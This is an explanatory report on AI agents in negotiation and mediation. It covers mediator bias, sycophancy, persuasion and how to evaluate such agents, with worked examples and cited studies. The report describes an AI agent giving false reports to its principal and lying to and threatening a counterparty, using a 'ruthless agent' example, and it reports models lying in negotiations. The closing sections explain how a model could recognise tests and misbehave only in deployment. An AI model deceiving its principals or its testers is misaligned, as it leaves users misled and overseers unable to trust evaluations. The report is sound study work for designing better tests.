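| Blackmailer's average gain | 0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $5 = $26.50 | 0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $1 = $27.70 |

The owner is $30 better off, and the blackmailer has a small reason to prefer the token. In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a general theory of such arrangements, which they called *safe Pareto improvements*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the agents would have played the original game, so the principals don't have to predict the outcome. In the example, the 70% chance that the agent pays doesn't matter, because the payments are the same in both columns whatever that chance is, and refusing to pay destroys something of value only when the shipment is threatened.

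Their theory also covers cases where both principals send agents. Two principals who can't agree on how to divide a territory could both tell their agents to treat a harmless contest as if it were a war. If the agents then bargain as they would under the threat of a real war, the side that would have won concessions still wins them, and nobody is killed if the talks fail.

This depends on the agents' behavior staying the same, but the owner has a reason to change it. Since a refusal now loses her only a worthless token, she would like the agent to refuse every time. If she tells it to, the blackmailer gains nothing by threatening the token and goes back to threatening the shipment. The blackmailer therefore has to be able to check that the agent still treats the token as valuable, which is difficult for the same reason that proving any other commitment is. The developer would also need a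 model that keeps valuing the token after anyone, including the blackmailer, has pointed out that it is worthless.

The arrangement could also attract more threats. It makes them cheaper to carry out, so people who wouldn't have risked $5 may risk $1, and the shop still pays $40 whenever its agent gives in. With three times as many threats, the shop would lose $84 on average instead of $58.

A surrogate goal also can't deflect someone who wants the harm itself. Deleting a token would gain nothing for a rival shop that wants the shipment gone so that customers have to buy elsewhere, or for an army that needs to destroy the bridge it threatens to bomb.

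## Can an AI mediator be fair to both sides?

A mediator might have stopped the quarrel over the cracked bicycle before it cost the buyer and the seller $350. But a mediator hears both sides' secrets, chooses which proposals they discuss, and often writes the agreement. At each step, it can favor one side without the other noticing.

### A dispute over a deposit

A tenant moves out of a flat, and the landlord keeps her whole $1,200 deposit because of a scratched floor. She wants all of it back. A court would find $200 worth of damage and order him to return $1,000, but she doesn't know this. They agree to try an AI mediator.

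An AI mediator can favor one side by relying on the longer account of a dispute. Suppose a landlord says a tenant scratched the floor. The landlord has done this before and sends four pages with photographs and a repair estimate, while the tenant types two sentences on her phone. If the model builds on the landlord's account, the two will discuss the price of a new floor, and nobody will ask whether the scratches were there when she moved in.

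Models seem to lean toward whoever is telling the story. In a small test with ambiguous social situations, *What Did They Mean?* (2026) found that models adopted the narrator's account in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person prompts, though chance could explain a gap of that size. The order of the accounts could matter too, since a mediator has to read one side first. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models as judges rather than mediators, using 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. They warn that a model may seem unaffected by skilled advocacy only because it is deciding by something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

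A model could make up for a short first message by asking good questions. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that interviews people before a mediation, and compares it with a human mediator on a conflict between roommates. The system also writes a report so that a human can check its work, and this report could show that one side's account still lacked detail.

After intake, the mediator usually talks to each side in private. Suppose the tenant confides that she would accept as little as $200, and the landlord confides that he would pay up to $800. The mediator must not pass on either figure, but its proposals can reveal them. If it always proposes the midpoint, $500 in this case, a landlord who knows this can work out from his own limit that hers is $200, and offer her $210. Agents that represent one side already leak secrets, and a mediator has to keep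 both sides' secrets.

Private talks also make it easy for a mediator to agree with each side in turn. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had cleared the poster in every case. Each model judged each quarrel twice in separate chats, once as the poster told it and once as the other person might have. DeepSeek cleared the narrator in both versions of 82.3% of quarrels through the developer API, and 43.0% through its consumer app. ChatGPT cleared both narrators 24.2 percentage points more often in its app than through the API.

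A mediation company would probably build on the programming interface, so the higher DeepSeek figure is the relevant one for its customers. The app figures matter more when two people each ask a chatbot about the same argument. But the models were given only one version at a time and had to return a one-word verdict, whereas a mediator hears both versions and doesn't have to blame anyone.

Flattery can make a settlement harder to reach. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got a flattering model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. An AI mediator that flatters both a tenant and a landlord could likewise make them less willing to compromise.

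When the mediator then proposes terms, it may pressure one party to accept them. If its developer has trained it to reach settlements, the easiest way to get one is to push whoever is likely to give in first. The tenant, who needs a reference for her next flat, may accept $150, and the company will count the case as a success. Fear can also be a reason not to mediate, for instance when one party has been violent toward the other. Human mediators often interview each person alone to check for this, but a model that communicates by text can't tell whether the person typing is alone.

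Even after a landlord and tenant agree on a figure, the wording can change the deal. "The landlord will return $600 after a final inspection" sets no date for the inspection. A standard clause in which the tenant gives up all claims against the landlord might also cover an injury on a broken stair that nobody had mentioned.

### Which settlement is fair?

The tenant's own agent has a fairly clear goal, which is to get her as much as it honestly can within her instructions. A mediator can't adopt that goal for both sides, because every extra dollar for the tenant comes from the landlord. It needs a standard of fairness, and different reasonable standards lead to different settlements.

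Suppose going to court would cost the tenant $500 in fees and missed shifts, and the landlord $100. Each rates a settlement from 0 to 10. The landlord's rating falls steadily from 10 if he returns nothing to 0 if he returns everything. The tenant expects to lose, so her rating rises from 0 if she gets nothing to 10 if she gets only $400.

| Standard | Landlord returns | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | $300 | Both rate the settlement 7.5 |
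| Equal division of the deposit | $600 | Each gets half of $1,200 |
| Equal gain over going to court | $800 | Each ends up $300 better off than after a trial |
| Legal rights | $1,000 | A court would order this |

Equal satisfaction penalizes people who expect little. The tenant is happy with $300 only because she doesn't know she would have $500 left after winning in court and paying her costs. Equal division rewards exaggeration, since the midpoint between the two demands would drop from $600 to $300 if the landlord also demanded another $600 for the floor. Splitting the gain over going to court favors whoever can better afford a trial, which is why the tenant gets $200 less than the law would give her. Following legal rights avoids these problems, but many people choose mediation to get things a court wouldn't order, such as a good reference or an apology, and the law is often less certain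 than in this example.

The model standards that American mediators' and lawyers' organisations adopted in 2005 define impartiality as freedom from favoritism, bias and prejudice. That rules out a mediator that is biased against tenants, but it doesn't show whether $300 or $1,000 is fairer. Treating both sides identically doesn't settle this either. Telling both of them what a court would probably award helps the tenant, while telling neither helps the landlord, who has been through this before. Some human mediators assess the strength of each side's case, while others think their job is to help people talk.

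A developer therefore has to choose a standard of fairness, and the parties should know which one. A mediator that aims to satisfy both sides equally may look neutral to a tenant who doesn't know she is owed $1,000.

### From group statements to angry sellers

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment with an AI mediator. Members of a group wrote down their views on a social or political question. The system, called the Habermas Machine, drafted a statement that they might all endorse, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, and Tessler reports that sharing opinions alone didn't have this effect.

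The researchers trained the system to win the group's approval. This makes sense for a nonbinding statement, but in a dispute over money, approval has the same weakness as satisfaction, and the tenant would approve of $300. *Computation and Deliberation*, a critique in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. People who argue face to face may learn to live with one another even if they never agree on a text. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models do such tasks.

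Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, tested something closer to a private dispute. They wrote 50 four-message quarrels about matters such as lost parcels and noisy dogs. GPT-4o and human annotators each chose a type of intervention and wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated GPT-4o's messages as good as the human ones or better in 84% of cases. They rated its choice of intervention as good or better in 62%. They preferred GPT-4o's choice in 22 cases and the human one in 19, and the rest were ties.

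The humans were the researchers themselves, and neither they nor the evaluators had training in mediation. The evaluators tended to mark down messages that said who was at fault. In one dispute, B refused to delete an embarrassing picture of A from social media. The human told B to delete it because keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a picture they both found funny, and the evaluator preferred this message. If the human was right about the law, GPT-4o's more neutral-sounding suggestion would have made A bargain for something A already had a right to.

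A message can also read well without helping. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations between several parties, based on six teaching cases from Harvard Law School. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, and GPT-4.1 mediated, using either simple instructions or a method drawn from mediation theory. GPT-4.1 also scored how far the parties agreed as the talks went on. The table gives the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, from the first ten turns to the last ten.

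| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Theory-based mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The theory-based mediator helped most in relative terms when the parties were competing. When the parties were avoiding difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator, perhaps because they interrupted people who were already making progress. Liu and colleagues also had a model rate how well each intervention addressed the problems in the conversation, and the ratings had practically no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then rose faster. They point out that a good mediator sometimes has to bring a disagreement into the open, which lowers agreement for a while. But the agreement score counts agreement of any kind,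 so a mediator that talked the weakest party into giving up would score well.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a customer, who was always played by GPT-4o. The customer said he had received the wrong basketball jersey and wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some sellers had an AI mediator running on GPT-5 models, some had a human mediator recruited online, and the rest had no mediator.

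| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences are small enough to be chance. A study would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between having the AI mediator and having no mediator. The evidence on emotion is stronger. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator spoke, with no significant drop in the other two groups. However, a model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's ratings of anger and hardly at all with their ratings of fear, the emotion that matters for spotting an intimidated party.

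The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human novices. There were signs that this produced better deals when the two sides cared about different things, though the result for the combined score fell just short of statistical significance. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue. In one message, the AI summarised what the buyer and the seller each wanted and then offered two packages. Such a summary is useful when both sides have stated their preferences openly, but it would have leaked confidential information if either had shared theirs in private.

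None of this shows whether the AI mediator favored one side. Hale and Gratch scored the buyer and the seller separately, but they were studying whether mediation raised the combined score. The mediator and the buyer also ran on models from the same company. A seller in a real dispute could reasonably object to that, as she would to a human mediator who worked for the buyer's law firm.

### Persuading both sides

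A mediator's job includes some persuasion. If the landlord thinks he can keep $1,200 for $200 worth of scratches, someone has to talk him out of it. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems can be more persuasive than any human mediator is likely to be.

Four experiments comprised 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to change a stranger's opinion on a British policy question. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

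The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The people being persuaded were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt a persuader had lied to them had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

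These systems were instructed to argue for one position, and none of them mediated a dispute. A mediator might be less persuasive because it is instructed to be even-handed, or more persuasive because people expect it to be neutral and have told it what worries them.

Suppose the mediator persuades the tenant and the landlord to agree that he will pay her $700 and she will repaint the flat. The painting costs her $300 in missed shifts and saves him only $100. She is left with $400, and he is $600 worse off. Both would have done better with $500 and no painting. They sign anyway, because the mediator has convinced each that the other will accept nothing else.

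When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A signed settlement doesn't weaken in this way, so the tenant may still be bound to finish painting long after she stops believing the mediator's arguments.

A mediation service could limit the length and speed of the model's messages, as the researchers did, though this would make the model less useful for explaining complicated terms. The service could also let either side cancel within a week of signing. That would give the tenant time to ask a friend or a housing charity about the deal, but it would leave the landlord unsure whether the deal will stand.

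### What is already in use

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator gets much of the attention, although it drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review instead of helping the parties agree. In an October 2025 fact sheet, the association advertised cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20% to 25%. These figures must be estimates, because the service had not issued any awards by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

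An arbitrator decides the case, so it can't talk one party into a worse deal, but the other party's lawyer can sway its decision. In the experiment by Suttle and Lillis, four models of different ability wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups decided the cases. Some of those set-ups used models that had also written arguments, three of the four in all. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Some advantage is reasonable, because the cases had divided real judges and better arguments should win more often in such cases. But each advocate argued both sides of the same cases, so at the upper end of that range the choice of advocate mattered more than the merits.

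Online dispute services are older than language models. eBay has long settled millions of disputes a year with software that takes the buyer and seller through fixed questions and standard remedies. This software can't flatter anyone or invent a legal argument, though the company that writes it still decides which remedies people see. The British Columbia tribunal that ruled against Air Canada also works mostly online and has people try to negotiate an agreement before it decides a case. Making a service cheap doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The European Union closed its platform for consumer disputes in July 2025 because few cases went through it.

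In peace processes, software has mostly helped human mediators learn what people think. In 2020 the United Nations held online dialogues with hundreds of people in Yemen and in Libya, using a program that grouped their answers and let them vote on one another's, while diplomats did the negotiating. A government would have good reason to refuse an AI mediator from a company in a rival country, since it couldn't check what the model had learned or who could read their private talks.

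### When the alternative is no mediator

Few people would hire a professional to mediate over $1,200, because the fee could use up much of the deposit. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* says more generally that the demand for mediation far exceeds what human mediators can supply. Its system handles only the preparation and leaves the joint session to a human. This is a sensible use of scarce mediators, but many disputes would still go without one.

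If the tenant would otherwise give up, even a poor AI mediator can help her. Suppose it tends to favor landlords and gets her only $300. She would end up with $500 after costs if she went to court, and nothing if she gave up. The mediator therefore makes her better off on average if the chance that she would have sued is below 60%. Most people with a small claim are probably much less likely than that to sue.

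But a cheap mediator also attracts people who would have done better without it. If a landlords' association offers the service free and puts it in every lease, a tenant who would have gone to a housing charity may settle for $300 instead. The association would also have a say in which mediator handles thousands of disputes, while each tenant would see only her own. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, lists neutrality, low cost and speed among the benefits that people expect from AI in legal mediation. People who expect an AI mediator to be neutral may not check whether it is.

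Some of these problems are easy to fix. The service could tell both sides at the start what courts usually award in such cases, which would help the tenant more than a sympathetic tone. It could also state the standard of fairness it uses, disclose who pays for the service, and let either side switch to a human mediator or leave without penalty. These measures would help less when one person is afraid of the other. In such a dispute, a settlement can be worse than none, and the mediator may help most by stopping and putting the frightened person in touch with someone who can help.

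## What an evaluation should measure

Most evidence about negotiating agents comes from scenarios in which researchers have agents act out an invented sale, quarrel or war, then score the outcome. Some people who work on cooperative AI think this is a poor way to find out whether an agent is safe. They would instead measure specific properties of the agent, such as how easily a counterpart can take advantage of it.

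### Scenarios or properties

The first scenario tests examined single choices. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) wanted to know how models would behave if people began using them to help with negotiations and conflicts. Each scenario's incentives had to match those of a known game, because the same choice can be selfish in one game and sensible in another.

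Such stories were hard to get. Chan and colleagues rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas that paid writers submitted, many of which described other games, such as Chicken. Paid raters rejected 264 of the 400 that a model wrote. When the researchers checked 20 of the rated stories, they disagreed with the raters on at least one point in 85% of them.

The models' choices were also hard to interpret. Seeing in a story that the players would meet again made no significant difference, although that is a selfish player's main reason to cooperate. Telling the largest model to act like a game theorist made it much less cooperative. These were GPT-3-generation models, but later researchers have had the same trouble with wording.

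Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, tested language models in whole negotiations. Two agents, such as a landlord's and a tenant's, exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, and each had a private table showing what every outcome was worth to it. Each model played both roles and both starting positions, so that the advantage of a favorable role wouldn't be mistaken for skill.

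The models faced copies of themselves (*self-play*) and other models (*cross-play*). Self-play can't measure how well a model haggles over a price, because a model that plays both sides averages half of the surplus in every deal. Self-play agreement rates can also be misleading. Claude 2 reached agreement in 61% of games against itself and 50% against other models, while the other four models agreed more often in cross-play than in self-play.

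The case for measuring properties came out of a 2025 workshop on cooperative AI. Its supporters object that a simple game leaves out most of what matters in a real negotiation, while in a complicated one it is hard to tell selfishness from arithmetic mistakes. Wording can also change the result, as it did when GT-HarmBench removed the stories and left only the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma appears many times in models' training data, so they may recognize it as a test. Cooperation can also be falsely reassuring, since an agent that isn't very good at pursuing goals may cooperate only because it failed to notice a chance to cheat.

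They propose studying how a property affects what happens when agents interact, and separately measuring how much of that property a given agent has. To study exploitability, for example, a researcher could run many bicycle sales with agents that differ only in how readily they believe that another buyer is waiting, and measure how much surplus each one loses. Anyone with a new agent could then test its gullibility on many short tasks, most of which needn't look like a sale.

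The workshop's list of properties also includes credibility (whether an agent can get others to believe its true statements), coerciveness, and whether the agent looks for changes that would benefit both sides. The list doesn't sort these properties into good and bad. For example, an agent that can't make a believable threat is less dangerous to others but may be easier to coerce. It also matters whether a test measures what an agent can do or what it tends to do, since an agent that can deceive may rarely try.

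Supporters admit that the approach depends on choosing and defining the properties well. If researchers leave out an important property or define it badly, their earlier measurements may be of little use. Supporters would therefore still use scenarios to check whether agents with certain properties behave as predicted.

This makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. A gullibility score is useful only if gullible agents lose money in negotiations, and testing that requires running negotiations. But a scenario alone often doesn't show why an agent did well or badly. Suppose a buyer's agent offers to collect the bicycle because it has worked out that the seller hates making deliveries. It may be about to ask for a lower price in return, or it may simply be giving in. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) argues that outcome scores can't distinguish the two. It instead compares,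 turn by turn, what an agent thought the other side wanted with how the agent's next offer changed and what the agent gained.

### Similar deals, different conduct

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on exercises from a business school's negotiation course. To compare the models, they had agents negotiate a contractor's price, a job offer with seven issues, and a license with payments that depended on regulatory approval. Each model played both roles against every other model. Three of them got almost exactly half the surplus.

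| | GPT-5.2 | Grok-3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the surplus | 50.2% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 94.4% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| Deals at least as good as walking away | 99.8% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Lies per 100 messages | 34 | 16 | 32 |
| Calculated its own gain correctly | 100% | 15% | 80% |
| Final answer in the required format | 100% | 100% | 62% |

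These models won similar shares of the surplus and closed deals at similar rates, so a customer who looked only at those measures would miss other differences between them. Grok-3 told half as many lies as the others but usually got its own gain wrong, so it could easily have told its principal that a mediocre deal was excellent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often broke the required format for its final answer by adding an explanation to an otherwise correct one. An automated marketplace might reject the deal for that reason, though a person would hardly mind.

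The lie rates are hard to interpret because they combine ordinary bluffs with fraud. A model counted the lies by comparing each message with the speaker's private instructions. It counted both a recruiter's invented legal ban on splitting a job between two cities and a homeowner's false claim, "That's truly my max." Lawyers would treat the homeowner's claim as an ordinary bluff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 50 lies per 100 messages when only the price was at stake and 23 when there were several issues, as one would expect if many of the lies were bluffs about limits. Without separate counts, we can't tell whether most of GPT-5.2's 34 lies per 100 messages were bluffs or fraud.

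Lying didn't pay much either. Telling one more lie per message than the counterpart was associated with getting about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus, which would be less than $2 on the bicycle. This is a correlation, so lying may not have caused the gain.

In a property sale with business students at the end of their course, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus. But the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought, so its role may explain some of the gap. In a job negotiation where students played both roles, they got 54%, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

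### A test built on the bicycle

To test an agent before the public uses it to buy and sell second-hand goods, a company must first give both sides private values, because otherwise nobody can judge how good a price was. In the bicycle sale, the largest possible surplus is $80, if the bicycle is delivered by Saturday.

The tester then varies the conditions. The agent should face a copy of itself, other models, a counterpart that follows a fixed script, and an attacker who tries to trick it. It should act for both the buyer and the seller, and go first in half of the runs. To vary the stakes, the runs should cover a bicycle sale, a car sale, and a quarrel over a cracked frame in which each side can harm the other. The user should be absent in some runs, involved only at the start in others, and involved throughout in the rest, because agents in Pan and colleagues' study behaved differently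 when a user was present. Combining four counterparts, two roles, two opening orders, three levels of stakes, and three levels of user involvement gives 144 versions.

Each version needs several runs because a model can behave differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small Llama model refused harmful requests and found that, for about 7.5% of them, the model's answer in a single run differed from its usual answer. Running each version of the bicycle test 20 times would produce 2,880 negotiations.

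An evaluation should include some negotiations in which no deal is possible. If the seller won't go below $140, even with Saturday delivery, and the buyer won't pay that much, the right result is no sale. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) scores agreements in such cases separately. Many models don't reliably walk away. When Zhu, Cui and colleagues were choosing models, they tested each of 232 models six times on a negotiation with no acceptable outcome, and only 149 walked away every time.

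| What to score | How to score it | Bicycle example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the surplus | The principal's gain divided by the largest possible total gain | At $70 with delivery in two weeks, the buyer gains $30 of a possible $80, or 38% |
| Efficiency | Both sides' gains divided by the largest possible total gain | The same deal creates $60 of a possible $80, or 75% |
| Limits kept | How often the agent goes past its limit, or agrees when it should walk away | It pays $105 for delivery in two weeks |
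| Truthfulness to the counterpart | False facts, with bluffs about the limit in a separate count | It invents a rival seller |
| Truthfulness to the principal | Differences between its report and the record | It leaves out the Saturday offer |
| Resistance to manipulation | Surplus lost when the same counterpart adds a trick | The price rises from $70 to $85, so the buyer loses $15 |
| Escalation | The worst threat it makes, and whether the other side had already gone as far | It answers a complaint by threatening a lawsuit |
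| Handing over to a person | How often it fails to ask when it should, and how often it asks needlessly | It pays $90 when told to ask above $80 |

An evaluation should measure both how often an agent fails to hand a decision over to the person when it should and how often it does so unnecessarily, because an agent that asks about everything would never fail on the first measure. Researchers often calculate the buyer's share of the surplus by dividing the buyer's gain by the total gain from the completed deal. For the deal in the first row of the table, this would give 50% and leave out the missed chance to deliver by Saturday.

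Negotiations that the agent abandons can also distort the results. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) excludes them from all three of its negotiation measures, so it lists them separately. Suppose an agent abandons 40 of 100 bicycle sales, all of which could have ended in a deal, and wins 60% of the surplus in the rest. Its average share is 60% if only the completed sales count, but 36% if all 100 do.

To evaluate a mediator, the tester would need to score the outcome for each side against a stated standard of fairness. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, for example, the tester could also reverse the order in which the two submit their accounts and see whether the settlement changes.

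### Two purchases at $90

A buyer wants a bicycle by Saturday and would pay up to $130 for it. He tells his agent to ask him before offering more than $80 and not to reveal that his flat will be empty all weekend. The seller would accept $50.

A careful agent buying for someone starts by asking the seller whether she can deliver by Saturday. She wants $105. The agent offers $75 and says, truthfully, that it needs the buyer's permission to go above $80. She lowers her price to $90 for Saturday delivery, or $70 if the buyer can wait two weeks. The agent passes both offers to the buyer, he chooses Saturday, and the agent accepts that offer.

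A ruthless agent starts by telling the seller that the buyer will be away all weekend and needs the bicycle for his trip. She wants $105. The agent falsely claims that someone else is selling the same bicycle for $85 and threatens her with a bad review. She comes down to $90, and the agent accepts at once. It then tells the buyer that she refused to go any lower, though it never asked her to.

| | Careful agent | Ruthless agent |
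|---|---|---|
| Price | $90 | $90 |
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 50% | 50% |
| Efficiency | 100% | 100% |
| Stayed within $130 | Yes | Yes |
| Asked before going above $80 | Yes | No |
| False facts told to the seller | 0 | 1 |
| False reports to the buyer | 0 | 1 |
| Private facts revealed | 0 | 1 |
| Threats | 0 | 1 |
| Resistance to manipulation | Not tested | Not tested |

Both agents get the same price, split and efficiency, and all three are as good as they could reasonably be. A tester shouldn't combine the rows into one number, because then a slightly better price could make up for a threat. It makes more sense to compare agents on price once they have met a minimum standard of conduct.

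Ordinary code can check the price, the limit and the approval. Deciding whether a statement was false takes a person or another model, and both make mistakes. Suppose an agent commits fraud in 0.1% of 3,000 negotiations, and the model that checks them wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag about 60 honest negotiations and at most three fraudulent ones, so a person would have to read every flagged record. Someone should also read a sample of the unflagged records to estimate how many frauds the model misses.

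### What 300 clean runs prove

The failures that matter most may be too rare to show up in a small test. If an agent fails independently with probability p in each run, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

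Statisticians call the shortcut the *rule of three*: after n clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Zhu, Cui and colleagues used six runs to choose their models, which is too few for the shortcut. The exact formula gives a limit of 39%, so a model that passed might still agree to an impossible deal fairly often.

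Safety tests are often too small to detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives harmful answers in 0.1% of cases would give none on a standard set of 313 prompts 73% of the time. The largest set the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, and even a test of that size with no harmful answers can't show that the rate is below 0.14%.

An upper limit on the failure rate also can't show which of two good agents is better. If both complete 3,000 runs without a failure, one might still fail once in 4,000 negotiations and the other once in a million. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes altering a model so that the failure becomes common, measuring the rate in the altered model, and using that to estimate the original rate. This could take far fewer runs, but the estimate's accuracy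 depends on the assumption about how the rate changes as the model is altered.

These limits hold only if the checker detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit after 300 clean runs is about 2%.

### Runs that resemble each other

The bicycle test's 2,880 runs aren't independent, because an agent that handles one version well will probably handle it well again. The limit would be about 0.1% if the runs were independent, but about 2% if the 20 runs of each version always came out alike, because the tester would then have only 144 independent results.

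The truth is usually somewhere in between. For m runs of each version, with a correlation r between them, a common approximation is:

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 20 runs of each version and a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same version, the 2,880 runs give about as much information as 990 independent runs, and the limit is about 0.3%. Even this is too optimistic, because the versions have much in common. A tester would learn more from hundreds of different goods, people and disputes than from further repeats of the bicycle sale.

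The choice of what to count as a separate test can change a safety claim considerably. In an experiment in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a detector raised no false alarms. The upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 13.9% if one counts the 20 separate components it checked, but 5.4% if one counts 54 combinations of component and operating condition. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components, which is the more cautious count.

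*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report results at or near zero. One OpenAI result is based on repeated attempts at a single task, which aren't equivalent to the same number of independent trials. The paper also points out that readers can't interpret a reported rate of 0% without knowing the number of runs.

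### Counterparts who learn

An average over random attempts is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who reuses whatever works, as the coffee-bean tactics showed. Suppose one wording in every thousand always gets the agent to reveal its limit. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 74% chance of finding none of them.

Even an unreliable trick becomes dangerous when someone can keep trying. If a trick works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 30 attempts will succeed. A report on manipulation should therefore say how many attempts the testers had and how long they spent looking, because a week of failed attempts by skilled attackers is better evidence that an agent resists manipulation than an hour of them.

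### Agents that recognize a test

In the years before 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain how tests of AI could go wrong. The argument applies to any model that behaves as if it were reasoning about the test, even if the model isn't conscious and has no desires.

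In one thought experiment, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times. There is initially an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to write insecure code. The company rejects it after one bad result. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random in 1% of tasks, the tests would almost certainly catch it, and after 1,000 clean tests the odds that the assistant is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

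That calculation fails if the assistant chooses when to misbehave. If it always knows whether it is in a test, it can behave perfectly until the company starts to use it, and the company learns nothing about its intentions from the tests. If it can't tell at all, it has to misbehave at the same rate, p, in tests and in real use. If it cares only about how often it misbehaves in real use, the number of times it can expect to do so is proportional to (1 − p)^1000 × p, which is largest when p is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it would pass all 1,000 tests 37% of the time and, when it did, would misbehave about ten times in 10,000 uses.

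Tests that an agent can't recognize limit its misbehavior even when they fail to catch it, because it must misbehave rarely to have a chance of passing. But a negotiating agent could get around these tests if something sometimes showed that it was in real use, such as a bank's confirmation of a real payment. It could behave well whenever it was unsure and cheat only after seeing such a sign. If no test includes a sign like this, running more tests won't catch the cheating.

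Kovařík and colleagues offer these as simple models and warn against reading too much into them. They acknowledge that some people think companies will always be able to build tests that look real, and that others would wait for more evidence before worrying. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no case in which an AI had caused significant harm by deceiving its testers.

Evidence is mixed on whether current models behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the transcripts of one evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on another model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the tests. The models in Chupilkin's study became much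 less willing to start a war when one added sentence told them that they were being tested. But in research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing remarks about being tested in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its output. Researchers look for this recognition with probes, which read a model's internal activity, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) relays a warning that a probe may be detecting the format of the prompt instead.

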